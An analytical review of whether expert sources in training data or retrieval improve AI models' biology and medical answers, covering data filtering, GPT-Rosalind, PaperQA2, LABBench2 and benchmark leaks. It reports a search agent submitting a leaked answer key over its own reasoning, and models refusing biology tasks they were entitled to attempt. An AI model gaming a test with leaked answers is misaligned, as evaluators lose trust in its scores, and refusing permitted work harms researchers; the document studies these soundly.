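A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised words, such as "pathogen". The strict filter removed every flagged document, which cut 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a short final stage. A milder version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that a second program classified as harmless, so it removed only 4.96%. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that every model, filtered or not,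 trained on 550 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of four-option questions about biology that could be misused. They had trained the unfiltered model until it got about 50% right. Because models can guess some answers from the options alone, the team also used a version that never shows the model the options together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models fell to chance level on this version, and their scores on a multiple-choice version fell too. Their scores barely changed on tests outside biology, which included 53 academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension.

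The team then supplied the missing information with the question. It took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. The filtered models performed well when they received the abstract too, which shows that they could still use facts from a passage even though they had not learned them in training. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so this tested reading more than expert reasoning. Gaps in training data can therefore greatly lower a model's closed-book score while barely affecting its open-book score.

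*Are Smaller Open-Weight LLMs Closing the Gap to Proprietary Models* (Stachura, Konieczna and Nowak, 2025) describes a contest in which several models answered biomedical questions using extracts from PubMed articles. In the first round, Phi-4, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, a medical one, both put the right answer first on 42% of the questions with short factual answers. The medical model is smaller and was built on a different base model, so its medical training may have made up for its size.

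*Deep Ignorance* does not support expert-only training, because O'Brien and colleagues removed text by topic, regardless of its source, and kept more than 90% of the documents. An expert-only corpus would keep specialist papers on every topic and discard most other text. General scores held up after the loss of 8% of documents, but they might not after the loss of 95%. The main corpus was also a filtered collection of web pages, so the model trained without the topic filter probably learned part of its specialised biology from the web.

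O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite specialised papers to contain false information, and added the results to the final stage of training. They expected the model to end up knowing even less, but found no compelling evidence of that, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess, and that the errors didn't create a coherent false belief because they were invented separately for each document. A mistake that many websites repeat in the same form, like the one about Mendelian traits, could do more harm. But if deliberate falsehoods did so little harm, scattered errors on the web probably didn't hold older models back.

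### GPT-Rosalind and LifeSciBench

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-science model, to approved organisations. The first version came out in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), this version beat the general GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, with the most notable improvement in DNA cloning. A June update allows a closer comparison because OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further, so the two models share a starting point, as in Jeong and colleagues' pairs.

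OpenAI compared them on LifeSciBench, which it built with Tacit Labs. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with PhDs and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Experts reviewed every task in at least two rounds, and a separate group of 453 reviewers then judged the tasks' realism and scientific basis. The model gets one attempt at each task, may browse the web freely, and writes an open answer. An automated grader scores the answer against an average of 25 criteria per task, and the answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. Experts also scored a sample of answers to check the grader.

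One task gives the model gene-activity data from a slide of cervical cancer tissue. The model must sort the locations on the slide into four groups, identify the main cell type in each and recommend targeted therapies. Recognising that two of the groups are tumour earns 10 points. Naming HER2 as a possible target earns 3, as does acknowledging that one kind of immunotherapy may work poorly in this patient. The points add up to 76, so a model needs 54 to pass. Adding the immunotherapy caveat to an answer worth 51 points would therefore change it from a fail to a pass.

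The table gives OpenAI's main results, including three other tests that it ran on the same two models.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench, average share of points | 51.9% | 57.6% |
| LifeSciBench, tasks passed | 25.7% | 36.1% |
| Tasks passed, text only | 29.9% | 45.1% |
| Tasks passed, with files or web links | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| LabWorkBench (laboratory protocols) | 55.8% | 63.2% |
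| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| GeneBench (genomic data analysis) | 20.4% | 21.6% |

The MedChemBench figures are far below the 58–85% that OpenAI later reported for newer models on a test of the same name, but it isn't safe to compare the two sets directly.

GPT-Rosalind's pass rate on LifeSciBench was 10.4 percentage points higher, but its average score was only 5.7 points higher. Many answers were probably close to the pass mark, where a small improvement turns a fail into a pass, as in the cancer example. The average score is therefore a better measure of how much the model changed.

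Better sources may explain some of that change, but OpenAI altered several things at once. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the added training data only as "related to beneficial life sciences capability". It also states that OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, which GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses. As a hypothetical example, if GPT-5.5 had refused 40 of the 750 tasks and would otherwise have passed half of those 40, refusals would account for 2.7 of the 10.4 points.

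Training in how to write an answer could also raise the score. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind scored 44.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 29.3% on tasks that require handling uncertainty and caveats. A model can learn to state caveats without learning any new biology. OpenAI was also well placed to teach what the test rewards, since *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* presents LifeSciBench as a way to measure and continuously improve the model. Even if the model wasn't trained on the test questions, it and the test reflect the same developer's view of a good answer.

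Liu and colleagues found the largest improvements in explaining mechanisms (8.6 points), designing experiments (7.9) and critique or validation (7.8). Scores rose by 0.1 points on criteria that required the model to construct something exact, such as a DNA sequence. Both models could search the web, which should have reduced the value of having more facts in memory. These results suggest that the model gained more from using or presenting evidence better than from storing more facts. OpenAI has described a similar aim. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), Joy Jiao, who leads the company's life-science research, said OpenAI designed the first GPT-Rosalind to be better at fundamental reasoning in fields like biochemistry and genomics.

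However, GPT-Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of the biological and chemical risk tests in the system card, and the exception was a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI notes that it hadn't specifically trained the model on virology. If the added training had improved biological reasoning in general, it should have helped with virology too. The gains seem to have corresponded to the subjects OpenAI trained on, much as the losses in *Deep Ignorance* corresponded to the topics the filter removed.

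Leaked questions probably don't explain the whole gain, because GPT-Rosalind improved by 7.4 points on LabWorkBench, which OpenAI wrote from proprietary data. To isolate the effect of the sources, OpenAI would need to train a second copy of GPT-5.5 in the same way, with the same refusal policy, on an equal amount of biology text from non-expert sources. Without that comparison, the 5.7 points measure the combined effect of everything OpenAI changed.

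### What developers disclose about their sources

GPT-Rosalind was not trained only on expert sources, because it started from the weights of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI says it trained on diverse datasets that include publicly available internet text. The system card doesn't identify the data added for GPT-Rosalind, which could be journal articles, database records, problems written by specialists or text generated by another model.

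Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 likewise lists public internet text, along with non-public data from third parties and data the company generated itself. Such descriptions rule out a corpus made only of expert sources, but they don't show how much of a corpus is expert biology or how often training repeats it.

Even a dedicated medical model can rely heavily on web data. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) reports a corpus of about 640 billion tokens, including 310 billion from the public web and 280 billion from licensed medical books and papers. Its developers rate the licensed material as higher in quality, but they still kept the web data after filtering it.

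The developers of Galactica and BioMedLM, both from 2022, openly said that they restricted the training corpora. OpenAI and Anthropic describe training the later models discussed here on a mixture of data, which contradicts the claim that these models improved because they were trained only on expert material. Developers may now give expert text more weight within the mixture, but the public descriptions are not detailed enough to test this.

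## How much does retrieving expert material improve answers, and does limiting the sources help?

Retrieval helps most when the answer is in a particular document that the model hasn't memorised. Five models gained 15 to 26 points on LABBench2 when they had search and code tools and more reasoning effort. But when researchers gave five older models extra text for medical exam questions, accuracy usually fell, and using PubMed rather than Yahoo Answers as the source made little difference.

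### How a retrieval system finds an answer

*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, a system that FutureHouse built to answer questions from scientific papers. A language model runs it as an agent, meaning the model chooses which tool to use next and can reuse earlier ones.

Suppose a user asks how tightly our protein binds its target DNA. The model turns the question into keywords, such as the protein's name and "dissociation constant", and a search engine returns matching papers. Software converts the papers to plain text and splits them into passages. It then turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and keeps the 30 passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

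A passage about protein binding in general may rank highly for closeness without containing the constant, so a language model reads each of the 30 passages alongside the question, summarises whatever bears on it and scores the passage for relevance. A table row giving 20 nanomolar should score well, unlike a description of how the team purified the protein. The system also attaches the paper's journal and citation count to the summary. Finally, a language model uses the best summaries to write an answer with citations.

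If the evidence seems insufficient, the agent can search again with different keywords. It can also collect papers that cite, or are cited by, those that already look relevant. In the most accurate runs, the agent averaged 1.26 searches per question and followed citations about once every two questions. FutureHouse reports more than four tool calls per question in total.

Even with a perfect library, the search may miss the paper that reports the constant, the ranking may drop the passage, or the summary may leave out the salt concentration.

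### What PaperQA2 achieved in 2024

To test the system, FutureHouse wrote LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions that also supplied part of LAB-Bench. Each answer appears in the main text of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. The question writers chose obscure findings from recent papers and dropped any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source.

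Solvers could also choose "insufficient information", so Skarlinski and colleagues report two measures:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

precision = correct answers / questions attempted

PaperQA2 reached 66.0% accuracy and 85.2% precision. Nine people who had or were pursuing biology-related PhDs reached 67.7% accuracy and 73.8% precision. They had about a week, could use any online tools and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and earned $3 to $12 per question.

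Dividing accuracy by precision gives the share of questions attempted, which was about 77% for PaperQA2 and 92% for the experts. Out of 100 questions, PaperQA2 got about 66 right and 12 wrong, while the experts got about 68 right and 24 wrong. PaperQA2's advantage, which the paper's title calls superhuman, was that it gave about half as many wrong answers, partly because it declined more questions. It did not get more questions right than the experts.

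The team developed PaperQA2 using 147 of the questions and might have tuned the system to them. The team wrote the other 101 after finishing most of the engineering, and accuracy on the two sets did not differ significantly.

Skarlinski and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system. Accuracy fell significantly without the summarising step, and it also depended on which model did the summarising. GPT-4 Turbo was the best, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B did worse than skipping the step. Every version could search the same literature, so these differences came from how well a model judged and condensed what it read. An evaluator who saw only the open-book scores could easily have credited those scores to the sources.

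A version that ran the tools in a fixed order was also less accurate, which the team attributes to its inability to revise a search. Following citations helped the system find the right paper significantly more often, but the evidence that it raised accuracy was weaker (p = 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Summarising ten passages instead of one helped considerably, and summarising 30 helped a little more. Better software for extracting text from the papers made no significant difference, probably because the answer to a LitQA2 question is usually in a single passage.

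The team also used PaperQA2 to write articles about 240 human genes. Experts checked 375 statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles, without knowing which was which. Among statements with a citation, the cited source supported 86.1% of PaperQA2's and 71.2% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's editors cite papers too, so this gap does not clearly show an advantage for expert sources over the web. Skarlinski and colleagues attribute it largely to reasoning, because PaperQA2 made 12 errors in interpreting its sources and Wikipedia's editors made 26.

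### Newer models with and without tools

LABBench2 offers a more recent comparison, using models from late 2025 and early 2026. In the table, "with tools" means the model had tools such as web search and code execution and also ran at high reasoning effort. The first pair of columns gives the mean score that Laurent and colleagues report across all task families. The second pair covers 100 questions about tables where the model already has the whole paper. Those scores come from *TableQA2 (pdf)*, a results page from Edison Scientific, the company behind the benchmark.

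| Model | All families, no tools | All families, with tools | Tables, no tools | Tables, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% | 82% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56.4% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% | 81% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 75% | 85% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score without tools but ranked third with them, while GPT-5.2 rose from fourth to first. A model that answers well from memory does not always make the best use of a search engine.

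The average gain across all families was 19 points, but it can't all be attributed to search, because the models also had more reasoning effort and could run code. The questions about tables give a rough check because they already supplied the paper, so the models didn't need to find it. Scores on these questions still rose by an average of 4.6 points. They started much higher, which left fewer errors to remove, but the share of errors removed was similar, at 23% on the tables and 29% overall. Some of the overall gain therefore probably came from reasoning effort and code.

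The benefit of tools varied widely between task families. Laurent and colleagues report that tools helped substantially with questions about papers, patents and clinical trials, where the best scores were 85.1%, 90.9% and 93.3%. Tools also helped with questions about supplementary files, but the best score there was only 36.8%. Laurent and colleagues suspect this score was low because supplements come in many formats, including spreadsheets, PDFs and images.

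Models also had difficulty with databases. The benchmark's questions require specific entries from 43 biological data sources, and the model has to find the right record among similar names and read the right field. GPT-5.2 scored 7.0% on these questions without tools, and the best score by any model was 45.3%. Nearly all of this material is expert-made and much of it is public, but it was difficult to retrieve.

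Tools also helped with DNA sequences, because a model that can run code can count letters or check a primer exactly. Laurent and colleagues found that tools narrowed the differences between models on these tasks. Models performed very poorly when they had to fetch the sequence themselves.

An outside re-run of GPT-5.2 in June 2026 came within four points of the scores that Laurent and colleagues had published, in all six settings it covered. It also showed that GPT-5.2 had refused about 40% of the 14 cloning tasks on biosecurity grounds, so low scores on those tasks partly reflect refusals.

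### Finding a paper and reading it

The three versions of each figure and table question in LABBench2 let Laurent and colleagues separate finding a paper from reading it. The best scores in each mode were:

| | Image supplied | Whole paper supplied | Paper to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 66.3% | 64.4% | 42.6% |
| Tables | 95.0% | 88.0% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.2 had the best score on figure questions in every mode. Out of 100 questions, it missed about 34 when given the figure, two more when it had to locate the figure in the paper, and another 22 when it had to find the paper first. A search tool that always found the right paper would therefore raise its score from about 43% to about 64%. Getting the rest right would require reading figures better.

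Models have more trouble finding the right table than reading it. The best model missed only 5% of questions when given an image of the table, but the best model missed 30% when it had to search for the table. A different model led in each mode, so the gap only approximates the effect of having to search.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-5.2 got hold of the figure it needed. If it never answered correctly without the paper, and read papers it found as well as papers it was handed, then

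42.6% = share found × 64.4%, so share found = 66%.

Yet GPT-5.2 answered 81.5% of the LABBench2 questions about the text of papers, and it had to find those papers too. The text and figure questions involve different papers, but the gap in scores suggests that GPT-5.2 often found the right paper but couldn't get a usable copy of the figure. Laurent and colleagues similarly concluded that models had become reliable at finding papers, while extracting information from them remained a bottleneck.

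BioASQ, a long-running contest in biomedical question answering, offers another way to separate the effects of search and reasoning. Ateia and Kruschwitz (2025) describe their entry in *Can Language Models Critique Themselves?*. Entrants answer once using passages their own system retrieved from PubMed, and again after the organisers add passages chosen by experts. A much higher second score means that poor retrieval lowered the first.

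However, models still get questions wrong when given good passages. Ateia and Kruschwitz tested a dozen models on part of an earlier round that came with expert-chosen passages. On questions with short factual answers, the models scored between 0.54 and 0.68, where 1 would mean always ranking a correct answer first.

*AstaBench*, a set of tests from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, gives agents standard search tools over a single collection of papers, so that differences between agents reflect reasoning more than access to papers. Ai2 also offers a version of LitQA2 that scores agents on whether they rank the right papers highly, not on their answers.

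### Expert and lay sources in the same system

Unlike the tests described so far, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) compares expert sources with ordinary ones, and does so on a large scale. It tests five freely downloadable models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of biomedical questions, with and without retrieval. Half of the sets contain questions from the public, and half contain questions for professionals or students.

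The retrieved text came from one of four collections. Two were expert: 16.2 million PubMed abstracts, and about 126,000 passages from 18 medical textbooks. The other two were lay collections, written by or for the public: 1.2 million posts from Yahoo Answers, and 112,000 exchanges between patients and doctors on the website HealthCareMagic. (Doctors wrote the HealthCareMagic replies, so "lay" describes the audience better than the authors.)

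The team also compared four search methods and found that none was consistently best. Each gave the model its top five documents. BM25 and TF-IDF match words, giving rare ones more weight. MedCPT compares meanings, using a model trained on PubMed search records. The fourth method merges the BM25 and MedCPT rankings by giving each document 1/(60 + rank) for each list and adding the two. A document ranked third in both lists therefore scores higher (2/63, or 0.0317) than one ranked first and tenth (0.0307).

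The table shows average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them from medical exams.

| Model | No retrieval | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 80.5% | 79.9% | 77.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 83.6% | 86.5% | 82.3% |
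| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 84.6% |

Retrieval lowered the score in 18 of the 20 combinations. The three small models lost between 1.9 and 7.1 points with every collection. Only Llama 3.1 70B gained, by half a point with PubMed and a tenth of a point with Yahoo Answers.

Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 2.1 points higher with the two expert collections than with the two lay ones. The advantage was less than one point for two other Llama and Qwen models and for Mistral, while Qwen2.5 7B scored very slightly lower with the expert collections. A separate breakdown of the same tests by search method gives averages up to three points lower, so differences this small mean little.

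On US medical licensing questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.1% without retrieval, 91.7% with Yahoo Answers and 81.1% with textbooks. Yahoo posts are unlikely to be a better source for a medical exam than textbooks, so something other than source quality, perhaps the length or layout of the retrieved text, was probably affecting the scores.

Retrieval slightly improved average scores on the seven sets of open questions. The largest gain for any model and collection was 1.18 points, from 13.06 to 14.24 on a 100-point scale. These scores come from ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording the model reproduces in the same order, so it is a poor measure of correctness. For example, if the reference is "The constant is 20 nanomolar", then "The constant is 20 micromolar" scores 80 despite being wrong by a factor of a thousand, while the correct answer "About 20 nM" scores 25.

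Nourbakhsh and colleagues also checked whether poor search was to blame. They took 100 yes-no-maybe questions about biomedical research for which, according to an AI judge, every search method had retrieved enough information to answer. With abstracts retrieved by BM25, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 41% to 66% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 41% to 58%. But both Qwen models failed to use the evidence they had, scoring slightly lower with the relevant abstracts than without them.

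The team then mixed in 20 unrelated documents. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 66% to 26%, and every model scored lower than it had without retrieval. Random guessing among three answers would get about 33%, so many of these scores were worse than chance, which suggests that the irrelevant text did more than make the evidence harder to find. The models may, for instance, have answered "maybe" too often.

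This sensitivity is the best argument for limiting the index to expert sources. However, expert documents can also be irrelevant. A peer-reviewed abstract about the wrong disease is as useless to the model as a forum post, so excluding lay sources would remove only some of the distraction.

The results may not apply to current systems. The models date from 2024, and the small ones handle long inputs badly in general. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83% to 10% when the team put ten worked examples in its prompt instead of one. The system also searched only once and had no step like PaperQA2's summaries to filter out irrelevant passages. Guangzhi Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that retrieval could raise accuracy on medical questions by as much as 18%, mostly using larger models.

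The exam scores without retrieval are also suspiciously high. Llama 3.1 8B got 83.8% on the US licensing questions, while GPT-4, a far stronger model, got about 82% with a plain prompt. Llama could have seen the questions before, or the marking could have been lenient. Either would leave less room for retrieval to raise the score.

### Coverage and selection

Nourbakhsh and colleagues searched each collection separately, so they compared expert with lay sources but never removed the lay sources from a mixed index. The effect of removing them depends on two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers are somewhere in the index. Selection is the share of those answers that the search puts in front of the model. Multiplying them gives the share of questions for which the model sees the answer:

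answers seen = coverage × selection.

Suppose an open index holds 80% of the answers and the search finds 60% of those. The model then receives 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of the answers. A restricted index has fewer competing documents, so suppose the search finds 80% of the answers in it. Restricting the sources helps if the smaller index still holds 65% of the answers, because the model then receives 52%, but hurts if it holds only 50%, because the model then receives 40%.

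The restricted index matches the open index's 48% when its coverage is 60%, because 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. With these invented rates, the restricted index can leave out up to a quarter of the answers in the open index and still do at least as well.

A developer could also use both indexes, with the system searching the restricted one first and the open one only when the first search finds nothing. If the restricted index covers 65% of the answers, the first search finds 52% of all answers. Another 15% are only in the open index, and finding 60% of those adds 9 points, for a total of 61%. With 50% coverage, the same calculation gives 40 + 18 = 58%. In both cases, searching in two stages beats either index alone, provided the system can tell when it hasn't found the answer. PaperQA2 chose "insufficient information" for 22% of LitQA2 questions and kept its precision high, so a system can do this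 at least some of the time.

A badly chosen rule for including sources can sharply reduce coverage. Ateia and Kruschwitz indexed only the titles and abstracts in PubMed, as did Nourbakhsh and colleagues for their PubMed collection. Such an index contains only expert material, but it would have almost none of the answers to LitQA2, whose writers deliberately avoided anything in an abstract. It would also lack a binding constant that appears only in a table. A rule that admitted full papers but not databases would exclude the material needed for another family of LABBench2 questions.

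Nor would a journal-only index always give one clear answer. Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 check the claims in 93 randomly chosen biology papers against the rest of the literature. It flagged 2.34 contradicted claims per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of the flags they reviewed. In one case, a 2010 study linked a protein called LEF1 to longer survival in colorectal cancer, and a study published the next year linked it to shorter survival. An index of peer-reviewed papers would return both. (When experts judged claims without seeing PaperQA2's reasoning, they agreed with it only 60% of the time, so the true rate is uncertain.)

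Choosing between two such papers requires judging each study, and models may be able to do some of this themselves. In one LABBench2 task, the model must say why experts excluded a named study from a systematic review. The best model gave an acceptable reason 90% of the time. The task is easier than real screening because the model is told that the experts rejected the study, but a model with this skill has less need for sources filtered by someone else. PaperQA2's journal and citation labels can also help models judge studies.

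Some commercial tools restrict their sources. OpenEvidence, a US company, offers clinicians answers drawn from medical journals and guidelines, and announced in 2025 that its system had answered every question on a US medical licensing exam correctly. That score is weak evidence of how much the journals and guidelines help, because GPT-4 had already reached 90.2% on similar questions without searching any journals. A more informative test would run the same model on new clinical questions twice, once with only journals and guidelines and once with the open web as well, and have clinicians mark the answers without knowing which sources the model had used.

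### Which questions need a text the model lacks?

PaperQA2's success and the losses on medical exams are easier to reconcile if retrieval can spoil answers as well as supply them. Let k be the share of questions that a model gets right from memory. Let a be the chance that retrieved text corrects a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

change in score = (1 − k) × a − k × h.

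Suppose retrieval corrects 10% of the answers a model would otherwise get wrong and spoils 5% of those it would get right (both rates are invented). Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.8% of the exam questions correctly from memory, so retrieval would change its score by 1.7 − 4.1 = −2.4 points. GPT-5.2 answered only 7% of the LABBench2 database questions correctly without tools, so at the same rates it would gain 9.3 − 0.4 = 8.9 points. Search of the same quality can therefore raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another, depending on how many questions the model already answers correctly without it.

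Medical exams test established knowledge that textbooks and websites repeat many times, so even small models have learned much of it. LitQA2 questions cover findings that appear once, in recent papers. The same contrast appears in the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without certain biology topics, which did poorly from memory but well when given the abstract.

The contrast also appears within the study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues. One of its seven open-question sets comes from BioASQ, where experts write questions and answers from PubMed papers. On these 80 questions, PubMed abstracts raised the ROUGE-L score by an average of 4.4 points across the five models. Textbooks raised it by 1.2 points and Yahoo Answers by 0.7. On the other six sets, PubMed made little difference and sometimes lowered the score.

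Expert sources helped when the questions came from those same sources. Textbooks are also expert sources but helped much less, which suggests that the match between question and source mattered more than the source's authority. Some of the 4.4 points may be an artefact, because an answer that copies phrases from an abstract will overlap with a reference answer based on that abstract. But copied wording can't explain Llama 3.1 70B's rise from 41% to 66% on the yes-no-maybe questions.

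Which questions need retrieval also changes over time. A finding that was new when FutureHouse wrote LitQA2 in 2024 may now be in a model's training data, along with reviews and web pages that discuss it. A newer model might then answer from memory, and the measured benefit of retrieval would shrink even if the search tool had improved.

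## Could the model have already seen the questions or found the answer key?

Benchmark questions spread online, so a model may have been trained on them or may find them through search. Two audits found search agents retrieving leaked answers, but those leaks explain only a small part of the improvement from search on hard biology and medical questions. Leaks into training data are much harder to measure and could explain more.

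### Why a leak is hard to recognise

If our question about the protein's binding constant leaks into the training data, the model's answer looks the same as one learnt from the original paper. Leaks through search are equally hard to recognise. The search tool might find the paper or a posted copy of the benchmark with its answers. Either would raise the score only when search is on, so switching search off can't show which one the model read.

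Adding expert sources can also bring in leaked answers. PubMedQA, for example, gives the model a research abstract without its conclusion and asks a question that the conclusion answers. Complete PubMed abstracts used as training data probably include many of those conclusions. If a model trained on them scored higher on PubMedQA, the developer could easily credit the quality of the new sources instead of the leaked answers.

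The effect of a leak on the total score depends on how many questions it covers and how much it helps with them:

inflation = share of questions leaked × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it).

A leak that covers half the benchmark therefore adds little if the model already knew nearly all the answers.

### The first measurement of leaks through search

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and runs model evaluations, reported the first measurement in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They tested three Perplexity search agents on GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict access there, but other users had uploaded open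 copies.

The agents retrieved a copy of the dataset for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% of those in SimpleQA, and 2–4% of attempts at GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different answer in the dataset, and submitted that instead.

Agents might retrieve copies more often for easy questions, so Han and colleagues reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 points. For Humanity's Last Exam, that implies the copies inflated scores by 0.034 × 15, or about half a point overall. That could change the order of two closely matched models, but it couldn't explain a large gain.

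The team also compared five search conditions:

| Condition | What the agent could search | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | Starting point for the other comparisons |
| No search | Nothing | All the help that search gives, legitimate or not |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | Help from that site |
| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face alone | The most that site could add |
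| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release | Help from later pages, including copies of the test |

Search greatly improved scores on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, where it roughly tripled the score of one agent, Sonar Deep Research. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of the gain, so most of it came from other pages, some of which may also have contained leaked answers.

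The date cutoff lowered scores on both tests but left them well above the scores without search. The drop isn't a precise measure of leaks, because the cutoff also excludes genuine research published after the benchmark. The cutoff can also miss leaks, because some pages have no date.

GPQA scores barely changed under any of the five conditions, so search explains almost none of these agents' overall scores, whether it found expert papers or answer keys. Han and colleagues conclude that the models could solve most of the questions unaided. That is plausible, but a model that had memorised the questions in training would also score the same with search off.

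Han and colleagues also tried search tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that several of these tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The 3% figure therefore describes Perplexity's agents in mid-2025 and may not apply to other products.

### Leaked answers on other websites

Copies of test questions also appear on exam-preparation sites, flashcard sites and forums. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these copies too. Its main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent from Alibaba, because the researchers could inspect every search it made and every page it read.

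Contamination can be divided into three types. In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include the address of a benchmark or exam site. In question-context leakage, the agent reads a page that contains the question or its source passage but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and the answer. An AI judge identified cases of explicit answer leakage. On a sample that people had also checked, it caught 83% of the leaked answers and had no false positives.

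The table shows how often the agent found a leaked answer and how accurate it was with and without search. The MMLU questions come from the medical and biological subjects in a broad academic benchmark. MedXpertQA and Medbullets contain medical exam questions.

| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
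| MMLU (medical) | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

MedXpertQA is the best evidence that search can help without leaks. Search raised the score by 12 points, but the agent found leaked answers for fewer than 1% of the questions, so those leaks can explain less than one point of that gain.

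On Humanity's Last Exam, Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated performance by up to 4%. But the agent found an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could account for at most 2 points of the 9-point gain from search. The 4% figure probably comes from questions whose search results included a suspicious web address, on which the agent scored 29.2%, compared with 24.8% overall. However, any address containing a word such as "quiz" or "test" counts as suspicious, and on MedQA and MedMCQA the agent did worse on the flagged questions.

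Leaks mattered more on MedMCQA, which dates from 2022 and draws on widely copied Indian entrance exams. Answers had leaked for 24.3% of the questions, and the agent got 94.9% of those right. Without the leaks, it might have done as well on them as it did on the other questions (84.9%), or only as well as it did without search (72.5%). Leaks would then account for 2.4 points (0.243 × 10.0) or 5.4 points (0.243 × 22.4) of the total gain of 15 points. This assumes that the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest.

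Finding a page that quoted the question without the answer didn't reliably help the agent. On MedMCQA it scored only 61.7% on such questions, possibly because it searched longer on hard questions and so found more pages that quoted them.

Wang and colleagues also tested commercial agents on 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have added very little. The earlier check on Google's search tool looked only for Hugging Face addresses, so it could have missed pages like these.

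Restricting search to a curated collection protects a test from leaks only if the test's questions came from somewhere else. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, found no leaked MedQA answers. But when Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which is built from PubMed abstracts, it found leaked answers for most of them (the paper gives both 65% and 78%). A researcher would want the tool to find the relevant abstract, but doing so spoils this test because the abstract includes the conclusion that PubMedQA withholds.

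### Leaks into training data

A search agent leaves a record of the pages it visited, but a trained model has no similar record of its training data. Researchers who can't see that data have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's answers.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested for memorisation by hiding parts of 513 MMLU questions and asking six models to fill them in. On average, the test flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised, far above the rate expected from random guessing. But someone who knows the subject can often guess roughly what a missing answer option says. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches but never recovered a missing word exactly, so the 72.5% may include a lot of informed guessing.

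A better test would also use text that the model cannot have seen. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a geography paper, tested whether models could pick an original description out of a set of altered versions. GPT-6 Luna picked the original 26.1% of the time, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. It scored 26.0% on descriptions that had never been published, so the small excess wasn't evidence of memorisation.

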